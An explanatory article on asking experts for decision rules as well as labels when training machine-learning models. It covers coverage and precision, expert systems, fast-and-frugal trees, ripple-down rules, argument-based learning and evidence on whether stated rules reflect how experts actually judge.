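# Asking Experts for Their Decision Rules as Well as Labels When Training a Model

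## Labels, rules and what each tells a learning system

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, a person can correct a learning system while it trains or runs. The correction is usually a label, which is the right answer for one case, such as "this email is spam" or "this scan shows a tumour". An expert often has a reason for the label that would apply to other cases too, and some researchers now also ask for that reason, written as a rule that a program can run. The idea comes from the expert systems of the 1980s, which were programs made up of experts' rules. A similar recent practice is to have experts write criteria for scoring the output of language models.

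Suppose an engineer looks after several hundred office computers, and each morning a model sends her predictions of which ones will fail in the next few days. It rates laptop A as healthy, but she looks at the readings and disagrees. Usually, she would only change the label from "healthy" to "trouble". She could also give the rule she used, that low disk space and repeated memory alerts mean trouble.

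The changed label settles how laptop A should be classified. Retraining on it may also help a little with other machines, since the model will then rate those that resemble A as more suspicious, but the label doesn't specify which resemblances matter. Laptop A also has an old graphics driver and had a busy processor on Tuesday, and the label doesn't rule out either as the cause. Her sentence about disk space and memory identifies the relevant readings. It also applies immediately to every machine that meets the condition, including a type of laptop that the company bought last week and that isn't in the model's training data.

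*Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation* (Nikitin and Kaski, 2021) describes work with a telecom company whose maintenance experts had their own rules of thumb. To the researchers' surprise, the experts could state these rules, and the rules improved the model. *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (Nikitin and Kaski, 2022) describes a deployed system that covers thousands of computers at dozens of companies. A program on each computer reports processor load, memory use, installed drivers and software alarms every two hours, and the model predicts whether a problem will follow. In an informal survey, the engineers said they check current warnings and compare readings such as free disk space with thresholds they have learned from experience.

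That system counts a computer as failing when its errors and warnings over the following days pass a threshold. So a rule that counts past alerts is partly predicting future alerts, which is easier than predicting that a computer will stop working.

### The basic terms, on eight computers

In label feedback, the expert gives or corrects the answer for one case. In rule feedback, the expert states a condition, which may hold in many cases, and the answer it points to. These heuristic rules are simple rules of thumb that can be wrong. The base model is the one trained on past labelled data before any rules are added.

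To make the engineer's rule exact, we define "low disk space" as less than 10 per cent free and "repeated" as three or more memory alerts in two days. The readings below are invented.

| Computer | Free disk space | Memory alerts in two days | Base model's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5 | healthy | trouble |
| B | 7% | 3 | healthy | trouble |
| C | 6% | 0 | healthy | healthy |
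| D | 45% | 14 | trouble | trouble |
| E | 8% | 4 | healthy | healthy |
| F | 60% | 0 | healthy | healthy |
| G | 3% | 7 | healthy | trouble |
| H | 52% | 1 | healthy | healthy |

Computers A, B, E and G meet the condition. Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule applies, so here it is 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent. Precision is the share of covered cases for which the rule's answer is right. A, B and G ran into trouble but E did not, so precision is 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent.

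Coverage and precision tend to move in opposite directions. If the engineer drops the memory condition and uses disk space alone, the rule also covers C, so coverage rises to 5 out of 8 and precision falls to 3 out of 5. If she requires five alerts instead of three, the rule covers only A and G and is right about both, though a perfect score on two computers is weak evidence that the rule is reliable.

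The rule abstains on C, D, F and H, meaning it gives no answer. This is different from answering "healthy", as D shows, because it had plenty of free disk space but failed for another reason. In Nikitin and Kaski's deployed system, a rule can return 1, meaning someone should examine the machine immediately, or 0.5, meaning there is not enough information to tell. The 0.5 is close to an abstention, but the system still includes it when adding up its evidence.

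The base model is right about five of the eight computers. Correcting the label on A brings that to six. Letting the engineer's one-sentence rule overrule the model wherever it applies fixes A, B and G but introduces an error on E, for a total of seven, one more than correcting the label. Instead of overruling the model, Nikitin and Kaski take a weighted average of its output and the rules' output.

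Suppose the company trained the model on desktop machines with large disks, where trouble came only after a dozen alerts or more. That would explain why it missed those three, because the new laptops have small disks. A computer that runs short of memory moves the overflow onto its disk, and when the disk is nearly full there is no room for it, so even a handful of alerts is serious. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. The engineer can allow for it because she knows how the machines work, and the training data didn't contain that knowledge. Nikitin and Kaski base much of their case on the claim that rules can extend to new distributions, though they need not do so perfectly. Her ten per cent threshold would raise false alarms on a machine with a very large disk, where ten per cent is still a lot of room.

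A rule can also produce more labels for the same effort because it covers many examples. As *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) points out, an expert who judges a single instance adds one label, while an expert who approves a candidate rule adds a weak label to every example the rule covers. A weak label comes from a fallible rule rather than from a person looking at the case. If the proportions in the table held across 400 computers, the engineer's rule would yield 200 weak labels, about 50 of them wrong. Experiments are needed to tell whether these are more useful than a few dozen careful labels, and the answer depends heavily on the rule.

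### Other things an expert can supply

An expert can give more than a label but less than a rule. The engineer might highlight "free disk space" as a reading that matters, without saying how little space is too little or what else has to be true. Highlighting is also quick. *Active learning with human heuristics* (Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments by Raghavan and others on sorting texts by topic, in which people marked relevant features faster than they labelled whole documents, and the marks improved the classifier.

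She might instead write a note about laptop A: "the backup program has filled the disk again, and this user never restarts". A free-text reason like this can be richer than any rule, but it doesn't commit her to any judgement about laptop B. Someone, or some program, would have to work out which other laptops it applies to. Nikitin and Kaski left raw-text explanations as a future generalisation of their method. Language models have since made it possible to use such text directly. *BC Protocol* (2026), a procedure for drawing out experts' reasoning through dialogue, treats chains of reasoning in ordinary language as the form of data needed to train a language model further.

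She might also rank the eight computers by urgency. *Beyond Labels* (2026) asks experts for rankings and selections of this kind, arguing that people are good at comparing and that most systems waste this ability by limiting them to yes-or-no answers. A ranking contains information about degree that labels and simple rules lack, but it covers only the items on the list. If a ninth computer arrives, the ranking doesn't show where it belongs, whereas anyone can check that computer against the rule.

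### Why systems built only from rules were hard to fill and maintain

Expert systems took rules much further, since they had no base model underneath. Whatever the rules did not cover, the program could not do.

In 1978, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and a group at Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1, later known as XCON, a program to check customers' orders for VAX computers and work out how the 90 or so components of each machine fitted together. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, the prototype of early 1980 had roughly 750 rules. Turning it into a product took more than 50 person-years and brought the total to about 3,500 rules. Somewhat under 40 per cent of the added rules made major refinements to existing knowledge, about 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and another 15 per cent or so were added because the company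 wanted the program to do more, such as laying out cables.

The system succeeded, configuring over 97 per cent of the VAX-11 orders, and Bobrow and colleagues judged the maintenance cost high but well worth paying. Even so, the company nearly cancelled the project three times, because people had expected an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. The rule base kept growing, to some 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

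Finding the rules was a separate difficulty. At Xerox, a team building a system to help design the paper transports inside copiers found that the knowledge was scattered over many engineers, so no single person could have dictated the rules. Some engineers could produce a plausible design but could not analyse whether it would work, and others mostly analysed their colleagues' designs. Researchers came to call the general problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes extracting and formalising expert knowledge as difficult, expensive and slow, partly because experts often could not put into words what their judgements rested on. *BC Protocol* adds that much was lost in forcing a judgement into discrete IF-THEN form, and that the finished systems were brittle in open-ended settings.

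Much of this difficulty goes away when a rule is treated as noisy evidence. Nikitin and Kaski treat each rule as a weak learner, a classifier that may be only somewhat better than chance but is useful in combination with others. The base model handles the cases that no rule covers, so nobody has to write 3,500 rules before the system works. The researchers ask experts for a rule only where the model has made a mistake. The system can give a bad rule a low weight and can keep rules that conflict with each other.

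Nikitin and Kaski give two different accounts of how much their method solves. Early in their paper, they say they did not design it to fix inconsistency among rules, which they call the critical problem of expert systems. In the conclusion, they credit it with resolving the knowledge acquisition problem. The earlier statement is safer, because weights can limit the damage from a contradiction but do not show which engineer was right or why. Rules also still go out of date. For example, the precision of the disk rule changes when the small-disk laptops are replaced.

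A weighted mixture of rules and a trained model also lacks a guarantee that expert systems offered. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that an expert system's conclusions followed from identifiable knowledge through explicit steps, if the rules were correct and the reasoning program was sound.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

Asking experts for their rules makes sense only if they have useful ones to give. The main reason to expect that they do comes from psychological research on fast-and-frugal heuristics, a programme that Gerd Gigerenzer helped to found. According to this research, people who must decide quickly on partial information look at a few cues and ignore the rest, and they often do well because of it. In *The power of simplicity*, Raab and Gigerenzer (2015) apply this to skilled performers, arguing that experts learn to rely on heuristics and learn which ones suit which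 situation.

A fast-and-frugal tree is such a heuristic for sorting cases into two classes. It is a short sequence of yes/no questions in a fixed order. At each question, at least one answer leads to an exit, where the case is classified. Both answers to the last question lead to exits, so a tree with three questions has four exits. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, add that the tree should use few attributes, with three as a common default, and use each only once.

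Their example is a soldier at a checkpoint who has to judge an approaching vehicle.

1. Is there more than one person in it? If so, treat it as not hostile and stop there.
2. If the driver is alone, is the vehicle slowing down or stopping? If not, treat it as hostile.
3. If it is slowing down, are there other signs of a threat, such as an intelligence report? If so, treat it as hostile, and otherwise not.

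Once an answer leads to an exit, no question further down can change the decision. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, call this property non-compensatory. They contrast it with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted values of all its inputs, so strong evidence from one input can outweigh evidence from another.

Each exit of a tree is the same kind of rule as in the computer example. "A lone driver who does not slow down is hostile" has a condition and an answer, and one could calculate its coverage and precision. The whole tree never abstains, because every vehicle reaches some exit. The engineer's sentence about disk space looks like one branch of a tree whose other branches she has not mentioned.

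Short trees can be surprisingly accurate. Raab and Gigerenzer describe a Michigan hospital where doctors were sending about 90 per cent of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25 per cent needed to be there. The hospital tried a chart of about 50 probabilities, used with a pocket calculator. The chart did better than the doctors, who disliked it because they did not understand it. Two researchers then wrote a tree with three questions: whether the electrocardiogram shows a certain anomaly, whether chest pain is the main complaint, and whether any of a few other factors is present. The tree missed fewer heart patients than either the doctors or the chart, and had a lower false-alarm rate.

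That result supports the accuracy of short rules, but it doesn't show that the doctors used one. Researchers built the tree, and the doctors' own decisions, which were influenced by fear of lawsuits, were slightly worse than chance. The checkpoint tree comes closer to showing that experts use such rules, since it was derived from interviews with military personnel. It cut false alarms by 60 per cent compared with unaided soldiers. Raab and Gigerenzer also cite a study of how burglars choose targets, which tested a heuristic that decides by the first cue to separate two options. The heuristic predicted professionals' choices better than a weighted sum of cues did, while the weighted sum was better at predicting novices' choices. That fits the idea that simple rules come with expertise, though a model can predict choices well without matching the thinking behind them. Phillips and colleagues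 likewise offer their own trees as predictors, not as models of how anybody decides.

Nikitin and Kaski assume that experts either use such trees naturally or can at least generate them easily. The second, weaker assumption is enough for training a model, because a rule that an engineer makes up on the spot is still useful if its precision is good. The experiment by Keller and colleagues gives it some support. They gave people either the checkpoint tree, a fuller tree that always uses all three questions, or a risk table. All three led to identical classifications, but people learned the fast-and-frugal tree more quickly, applied it more accurately under time pressure and remembered it better in a surprise test. So people can remember and use such trees. Producing one is a further step, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) emphasises that experts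 have trouble articulating tacit knowledge.

If experts judge by short rules, their labels are less reliable than they look. Ravichandran and colleagues simulated this on 15 datasets, with a fast-and-frugal tree or another simple heuristic in place of the human labeller. The learning algorithms, which choose which cases to ask about, did significantly worse, sometimes below random. A heuristic errs the same way each time, so its errors don't tend to cancel out over many labels as random ones do. An engineer who labels computers by her disk rule before any of them has failed will mark laptop E and every laptop like it as trouble. The model then learns her mistake without anyone having seen the rule that produced it.

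## How to ask an expert for a rule

A broad question such as "how can you tell that a computer is about to fail?" is a poor way to start asking the engineer for her rule. In *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, Možina writes from experience that experts can't provide all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results from the learning program first. Single cases are easier to talk about. A chess player would struggle to say in general when a move is good, but can give reasons for an opinion about one move in one position, as Možina, Guid and colleagues point out in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*.

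Three protocols for getting rules from an expert each start by showing her a single case. They differ in which case she sees, what she sees with it, what she must answer and when she must revise her answer.

| | Nikitin and Kaski | Ripple-down rules | Argument-based machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | One the model got wrong | One the system got wrong in daily use | The one the current rules predict worst |
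| Shown beside it | The right answer and the model's answer | An earlier case that led to the faulty rule | The right answer, and later a counterexample |
| Question | What rule would give the right answer? | What separates this case from the earlier one? | Why does this case have this answer? |
| Revision | When the rule fails on a later mistake | Until the rule excludes the earlier cases | As long as the program finds counterexamples |

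### Which case to show

Suppose two laptops had trouble last week. The model had put the chance of trouble at 45 per cent for the first and 3 per cent for the second, so with a cut-off at 50 per cent it was wrong about both. A third laptop, which nobody has looked at yet, scored 51 per cent.

Nikitin and Kaski would ask about either of the first two, because they want rules only where a prediction was wrong. Finding such a case requires someone to know the right answer. Nikitin and Kaski leave open how the expert picks which predictions to check, but they suggest an upper confidence bound as a natural choice. This score adds an allowance for uncertainty to the model's estimate.

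A designer who preferred uncertain cases would pick the third laptop. Active learning systems often choose such cases when they request labels, and nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. But this method misses cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence. The base model in the office example, trained on desktops, may give a laptop with five memory alerts a very low chance of trouble, and an engineer who saw only uncertain cases would never see that laptop.

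Argument-based machine learning would pick the second laptop. Its "critical example" is the case with the highest probabilistic error, which is roughly how far the predicted probability of the right answer falls short of 1. The error is 0.97 for the second laptop and 0.55 for the first. A program may predict a case well only because it has already learned from it, so Možina and colleagues measure the error by cross-validation. They divide the labelled cases into, for example, ten parts, train the program on nine and have it predict the tenth, and continue until every case has been predicted. They repeat the whole process, for example four times, and average the errors for each case.

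A case can have a large error because its label is wrong or because of something no sensor measured, such as spilled coffee. The expert may therefore answer "I don't know", and the program then looks for another critical example.

Ripple-down rules need no selection procedure as long as an expert already reads the system's output. The first such system in routine use, PEIRS, wrote comments on about 100 laboratory reports a day at a Sydney hospital in the early 1990s, and a pathologist checked them. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book by Paul Compton and Byeong Ho Kang, laboratories that use its commercial successor now issue over 80 per cent of their patient-specific reports without human validation. A mistake in one of these unchecked reports leads to a new rule only if somebody notices it later. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards,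 2009) describes a partial remedy, in which the program kept a profile of the values allowed for each conclusion and warned the pathologist when a case fell outside it.

### Stating, reusing and amending a rule

In Nikitin and Kaski's procedure, the model makes predictions for a new batch of cases and the expert checks some of them. For each mistake, she gives a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false.

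The researchers tried two versions with ten participants each. In one, participants first wrote rules for telling apart two classes in an artificial dataset, then saw points that the model had misclassified. If a participant's existing rule classified a point correctly, they could offer it again; otherwise, they could change it. In the other version, participants read product reviews one at a time, with the model's prediction and the correct class, and wrote a rule that would help predict the correct class. They often used simple conditions, such as the presence of a phrase, and sometimes regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The participants wrote 281 rules in total.

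This would be quick for the engineer at first. She states her rule about disk space and memory alerts when she sees laptop A and can reuse it when the next mistake is laptop B. But if the mistake after that is a laptop with 12 per cent of its disk free and six alerts, she has to raise her ten per cent threshold.

Her rule's error on laptop E, a healthy machine, is harder to catch. The base model was right about E, so she doesn't see it when she reviews the model's mistakes. She would find the error only in a later round, if the model got E wrong once it included her rule.

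### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules were developed because Garvan ES-1, a program for diagnosing thyroid disorders that went into routine use in 1984, was hard to maintain. Compton (2013) recalls in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* that its knowledge base doubled over four years while its accuracy rose from 96 to 99.7 per cent. Rules in a conventional system interact, so whoever made a small correction had to check for unintended changes to conclusions elsewhere.

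The maintainers also noticed that experts never described how they had reached a judgement. Instead, the experts justified it, and the justification varied with the context (Kang, Preston and Compton, *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*). Under the protocol, the expert therefore only has to give a justification, and sees another case next to the new one to fix the context.

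The rules form a tree. When a rule gives a wrong conclusion, the expert leaves it unchanged and adds an exception beneath it, which overrides the rule whenever the exception's own condition holds. The system stores the case that prompted each rule as that rule's cornerstone case. A new exception must not apply to the cornerstone case of the rule above it.

Richards gives an example with animals. Suppose a system's only rule about croaking came from a frog, so it labels any animal that croaks a frog. The next animal is a toad, which also croaks. The expert enters "toad" and has to name a feature that distinguishes it from the stored frog, such as its short back legs. The system now labels croaking animals with short back legs as toads, and still labels the original frog correctly.

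In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton work through a real case from the thyroid system, which identifies its diagnoses by number.

1. Patient 41 has low values for T3 and FTI, two measures of thyroid hormone, which points to diagnosis 32. An exception to that rule gives diagnosis 11 if TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. Hers is high, so the system returns 11.
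2. The expert rejects this and enters 15.
3. The system brings up patient 25, the cornerstone case for the TSH exception, and the expert compares the two. Patient 41 is sick and patient 25 is not. Patient 25 is ovulatory and patient 41 is not. Patient 41 also has a high value in a field for borderline TSH, which is empty for patient 25.
4. The expert chooses "sick". The system attaches a new exception below the TSH rule, giving diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick.

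Patient 25 keeps her diagnosis, and the new rule can affect only patients who would otherwise have received 11 from the TSH exception. The expert could have made the rule narrower by requiring all three differences. Gaines and Compton leave that choice to the expert because a list of differences doesn't show which ones matter medically.

This check protects only stored cases. If the system had correctly given diagnosis 11 to a hundred other sick patients without anyone storing their cases, the new rule would switch any similar patient to 15. One solution is to store more cases and make the new rule exclude every stored case that has a different conclusion, though this may take more than one feature. Suppose the new case is an old laptop that is always on, and the rule must exclude two stored cases, an old laptop that its user switches off at night and a recent one that is always on. "Always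 on" excludes the first and "old" excludes the second, so the rule needs both features.

Kang and colleagues handle this by showing the expert one stored case at a time. She picks a difference, which becomes a condition of the rule, and the program drops every stored case that the condition excludes. She then repeats this with one of the remaining cases until none are left. They worried that this might take too many rounds, but Richards reports that in simulations and in practice, experts had a precise enough rule after two or three cases.

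Having to name a difference may also improve the expert's judgements. *Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton and Kang, 2021) describes a project in which doctors estimated how likely it was that pathology companies were paying kickbacks to general practitioners. The estimates were somewhat inconsistent, but became more consistent when the doctors had to justify judging a case differently by naming a feature that set it apart.

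The tree can also sit on top of a trained model. *Paul Compton's home page* calls this a wrapper, because the underlying system's answer stands unless a ripple-down rule overrides it. In a 2023 credit-risk study, Compton and his colleagues used the approach on training cases that a machine-learned model had misclassified because it had too few examples like them.

### The pathology logs

Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company founded by people who had worked on PEIRS, sells ripple-down software to pathology laboratories and logs how they use it. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides from the University of New South Wales, summarises the logs for seven knowledge bases that pathologists built at one very large private practice. The systems interpreted 6,302,456 cases, and the pathologists added 16,558 rules, or about one for every 380 cases. Adding the rules took 353 hours, or 77 seconds each.

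The configuration program R1 took its developers far longer per rule, but that time covered all the work of making a product, whereas the 77 seconds cover only a small part of it. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains that a pathologist who decides to add a rule has already spotted the feature that calls for it and only has to select it on the screen. The 77 seconds also exclude the few days of training pathologists need, any initial rules the company's staff write, and the major task of connecting the software to a laboratory's information system.

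The slides include an error rate of 0.2 per cent with a question mark beside it. The question mark seems justified, since a log of corrections contains only the errors that somebody noticed.

A better argument for the method is that adding rules stays fast as the knowledge base grows. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011), in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, found from the company's logs that experts kept adding rules for years and could do so very rapidly however large or old the knowledge base was. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that users of one 3,000-rule base spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in later years. Richards contrasts this with traditional systems, where each addition takes longer as the base grows.

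The best direct comparison with conventional rule building comes from Garvan ES-1. Gaines and Compton report that when its developers rebuilt it with ripple-down rules, its roughly 650 rules became about 550 simpler ones. The rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour, which is forty times as fast over an eight-hour day. Some of the gain was probably due to familiarity, because the old system already covered the same diagnoses. Compton also helped to invent the method and owns a small stake in the company, so independent timings would be more convincing.

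### Argument-based machine learning and the bad bishop

The expert writes the finished rule herself in the first two protocols, but in argument-based machine learning she gives only reasons, and a learning program builds the rule around them.

An argument is a set of reasons attached to one labelled example, and it doesn't have to hold for any other. The program, ABCN2, learns a set of if-then rules from all the examples. For every example that has arguments, at least one rule covering it must include at least one of those arguments among its conditions. If the engineer says that laptop A had trouble because its disk space was low, some rule that covers A must include low disk space as a condition. The program can add further conditions, and it works out from the data how low is "low", so the engineer doesn't have to supply the ten per cent threshold.

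After each new argument, the program looks for a counterexample. This is an example whose right answer differs from that of the critical example, whose prediction has become worse since the expert gave the argument, and which the rules now explain using that argument. Laptop E could easily qualify once the engineer has given her reasons for A. She would then have to say why A had trouble and E did not. She might answer that E's user restarts it every evening, which none of the readings show.

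Možina and colleagues tested the method in 2008 on a chess concept, the bad bishop. Bishops move diagonally, so each stays on squares of one colour. By the traditional definition, a bishop is bad if its own pawns stand on squares of that colour, where they restrict its movement. Chess players broadly agree on the idea but find it hard to define exactly.

Two strong players, a woman grandmaster and a FIDE master, judged the bishop in each of 200 positions from real games and called 78 of the bishops bad. The researchers described each position by the roughly 100 features that Crafty, an open-source chess program, uses to evaluate positions. ABCN2 learned four rules from half of the positions, without any arguments, and classified 72 per cent of the other half correctly.

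The first critical example was a black bishop that the players had judged not bad but the rules got wrong. When asked why, the players said that the pawns on the board did not seriously restrict its mobility. Crafty's feature for bishop mobility counted every piece in the way, not only pawns, so the researchers programmed a new feature, the number of squares the bishop could reach if only pawns blocked it. They then attached to the example the argument that this number was high.

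The program then found a counterexample, a bishop that had high mobility by the new measure but that the players had called bad. Asked why this bishop was bad and the first was not, the players replied that the second bishop had more pawns on squares of its own colour, and that some of them stood in the centre, where they hindered it further. This led to another feature, a score for such pawns. The players helped to draw up a table of weights for it, based on how central each pawn was. The argument for the first bishop now combined high mobility with a low pawn score, and the program found no more counterexamples.

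Under the resulting rule, a bishop is not bad if it can reach at least four squares and its pawn score is at most 32. The players had said only "high" and "low", and the program chose both numbers. The rule covered 39 of the 100 learning positions, and the players had judged the bishop not bad in all of them.

In a later exchange, the players said that another bishop was bad because its own pawns blocked both of its diagonals. The program produced a counterexample, a bishop that had blocked diagonals but wasn't bad, and the players explained that this bishop and the black queen together threatened the opponent's king. That was a good reason, but expressing it would have taken several very sophisticated features, so the program moved on to a different counterexample. This time the players pointed to the bishop's mobility, for which a feature already existed.

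After eight critical examples, seven arguments and five new features, accuracy on the test positions reached 95 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the features alone, because three learning methods that couldn't use arguments, including logistic regression and a decision-tree learner, also became more accurate when given the new features. ABCN2 still did better than all three, which suggests that the arguments helped too. The researchers didn't test randomly chosen examples instead of critical ones, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of cases contributed.

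The two players also co-wrote the paper and had judged the test positions themselves, so the 95 per cent measures agreement with their own opinions. That is still useful for capturing what an expert thinks, and the two players had found that they could not, in practice, define a bad bishop by hand.

### Asking outright or offering candidates

Judging a rule takes less effort than writing one, so a program could propose a rule such as "less than 10 per cent of disk free and at least three memory alerts" and let the engineer accept it, reject it or change the numbers. Some systems rely completely on such judgements. In Interactive Weak Supervision, for example, people only say whether a proposed rule is useful.

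Early ripple-down systems did something similar on a smaller scale. They listed the differences between the new case and its cornerstone case, and the expert chose from the list. According to Richards, many later systems dropped the list because it grew too long for experts to review. Long lists are a particular risk in a field like pathology, where PEIRS could receive results for up to 200 different substances.

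An expert can still choose badly from a short list of differences. Kang and colleagues replaced the human with a simulated expert, which chose conditions using rules that a machine-learning program had derived from the complete dataset. In one version, it ignored those rules and picked differences at random, though every pick still separated the new case from the stored one. The systems built this way made more errors than those of the other simulated experts, on data from chess endgames, thyroid diagnosis and noughts and crosses. The experts that used the rules had an unfair advantage, since those rules came partly from the test cases. But the result suggests that an expert who clicks on the first plausible item will build a worse system than one who thinks about which difference matters.

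Candidate rules also can't include a feature that nobody has defined yet. The chess players needed "mobility, counting only pawns" for the first critical example, and a program that proposed rules from Crafty's features could never have offered it. The same would apply to the engineer's remark about nightly restarts.

In one older technique, the expert compares cases and names a feature that distinguishes them. As Compton describes it, the interviewer asks a person to choose three objects and then say how two of them are alike and different from the third. The engineer might choose A, G and E and say that the users of A and G never restart their machines. That answer would add a feature to the system without the engineer having to write a rule.

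Gaines and Compton favour having experts write rules by hand at first, when data are scarce and the relevant features unclear, and letting a program generate them later, when there is a large database and the features are well defined. That fits the evidence from chess, where the early questions produced new features. None of these researchers gave the same experts both tasks, so we still don't know how much time candidates save or how much they reduce quality.

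### Signs of a bad session

In Nikitin and Kaski's study with artificial data, participants with little experience tended to write overcomplicated rules and often changed them as new points came in, while experienced participants wrote simple, precise rules. Most of the rules needed only two levels of questions. The study had only ten participants, and the researchers give no counts for the two groups, but overcomplicated rules are easy to spot. If an engineer needs six conditions to explain one laptop, they are probably describing that laptop rather than giving a general rule.

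An expert can reasonably change a rule, as the chess players did whenever a counterexample required it. They kept their point about mobility and added one about pawns. It would be more worrying if an expert blamed disk space for the first failure, processor load for the second and an old driver for the third, dropping the previous explanation each time. More cases from that person would probably not help, and it may be better to ask someone who knows the machines.

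If the same ripple-down rule keeps needing exceptions after the usual two or three, the system may lack a feature for the concept the expert has in mind. According to the University of New South Wales slides, unsuitable concepts make knowledge acquisition take much longer and the trees grow much larger. The sensible response is to stop asking for rules and define a new feature, as the researchers did five times in the chess study.

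The clearest sign of a missing feature is a pair of cases with identical readings but different right answers, because no rule based on those readings can separate them. Gaines and Compton suggest filling in any missing values or adding a new feature. If neither is possible, the system can give both answers, with an estimate of how likely each one is.

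## Whether stated rules match how experts actually judge

An engineer can state a clear rule and stick to it consistently without having used it to make her judgments. When she says that low disk space and repeated memory alerts mean trouble, she may mean that computers with these signs tend to fail, that she uses these signs to identify computers likely to fail, or both. Either claim can be true without the other.

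An engineer's stated rule can help train a model to predict failures if it works when a program applies it, even if the engineer actually judges some other way. The chest-pain decision tree worked in Michigan even though researchers, not the doctors, wrote it.

The claim about the engineer matters when someone wants to copy or examine her judgement. A system meant to choose schools as a particular parent would has to weigh what the parent weighs, because no later event proves a choice right. An auditor also needs to know what actually drove a decision. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found that smoking led some general practitioners not to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients they themselves rated as high-risk. If one of those doctors withheld the drug because a patient smoked, but told him his cholesterol was too low for treatment, the explanation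 would be false even if cholesterol were an excellent guide to who needs the drug.

### People often misreport what influenced them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against self-report. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

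Another experiment measured the accuracy of such reports. Women read a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and rated her. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, so they could calculate how much each detail affected the ratings. The women also estimated these effects. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, their estimates correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

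A second group never saw the file and guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. They did about as well as the readers on all four ratings and reached 0.98 on intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out what would plausibly have influenced them rather than recalling how they judged. This gives the right answer when the real influence is a plausible one, such as good grades for intelligence.

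These studies don't show how often experts are wrong about how they judge, because most participants were students or shoppers and the researchers picked situations where they expected mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson expected car mechanics to report fairly accurately how they tell ignition trouble from carburettor trouble, because mechanics learn formal rules for it. By the same reasoning, the engineer's disk rule may be something she learned in training and could have recited before she saw laptop A. If so, the rule is weak evidence about her thinking, but it could still be a good rule.

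### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

Policy capturing, also called judgment analysis, is a way to find out what an expert responds to without asking her. A researcher records her judgments of many cases that differ on several cues, or pieces of information, then uses regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce those judgments. *Noise and SJT* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes this as recovering the consistent policy beneath a person's inconsistent judgments. The researcher can then compare the fitted weights with the importance the expert says she gives each cue.

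In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues compared doctors' stated policies with policies fitted to their judgments of 130 imaginary patients. The patients were described by 13 cues, including cholesterol level and other risk factors for heart disease. According to Harries's thesis, about four of the cues influenced the average doctor. The doctors' stated policies matched their fitted ones moderately well, but they tended to overrate certain cues. Their stated policies were also more alike than their fitted ones, as one would expect if the doctors were partly describing a shared ideal.

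In a follow-up, doctors had to choose which cues to reveal for each patient. Their stated policies resembled the cues they looked at more than the cues that changed their decisions. An engineer who opens the processor-load graph every morning but never changes her mind because of it could make the same mistake. She might add a condition about processor load to her rule, which would make the rule cover fewer cases for no benefit.

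Even when people misjudge what matters to them, their stated weights can lead to the same choices. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents' ratings of what mattered in a school correlated only 0.39 on average with the weights fitted to their choices. Yet using the parents' stated weights instead would have changed only 16 per cent of the choices, because different weights often lead to the same school. That may be tolerable in a rough prediction, but it is a lot of wrong choices for a system meant to act on a parent's behalf.

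The most favourable recent evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They argue that earlier studies wrongly assumed everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes, when many people use shortcuts such as deciding by a single attribute. In their experiments, only 40 per cent of participants used the full weighted sum. They fitted a suitable model to each person's 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. The weights people stated correlated with the fitted weights at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

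Morris and colleagues also paid observers to study another person's choices and infer how that person had made them. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. This is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know no more about their own judgements than an outsider could guess. But participants were much better at reporting which attributes mattered than how they had combined them. Only 35 to 47 per cent correctly identified their whole method, though about 17 per cent would have done so by guessing. If experts are similar, the engineer's report that disk space mattered deserves more trust than her account of exactly how she combined it with memory alerts. That would favour argument-based machine learning, which asks her only for reasons.

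These participants were members of the public choosing for themselves. The researchers had told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, an instruction that an engineer who has spent ten years checking laptops has not had.

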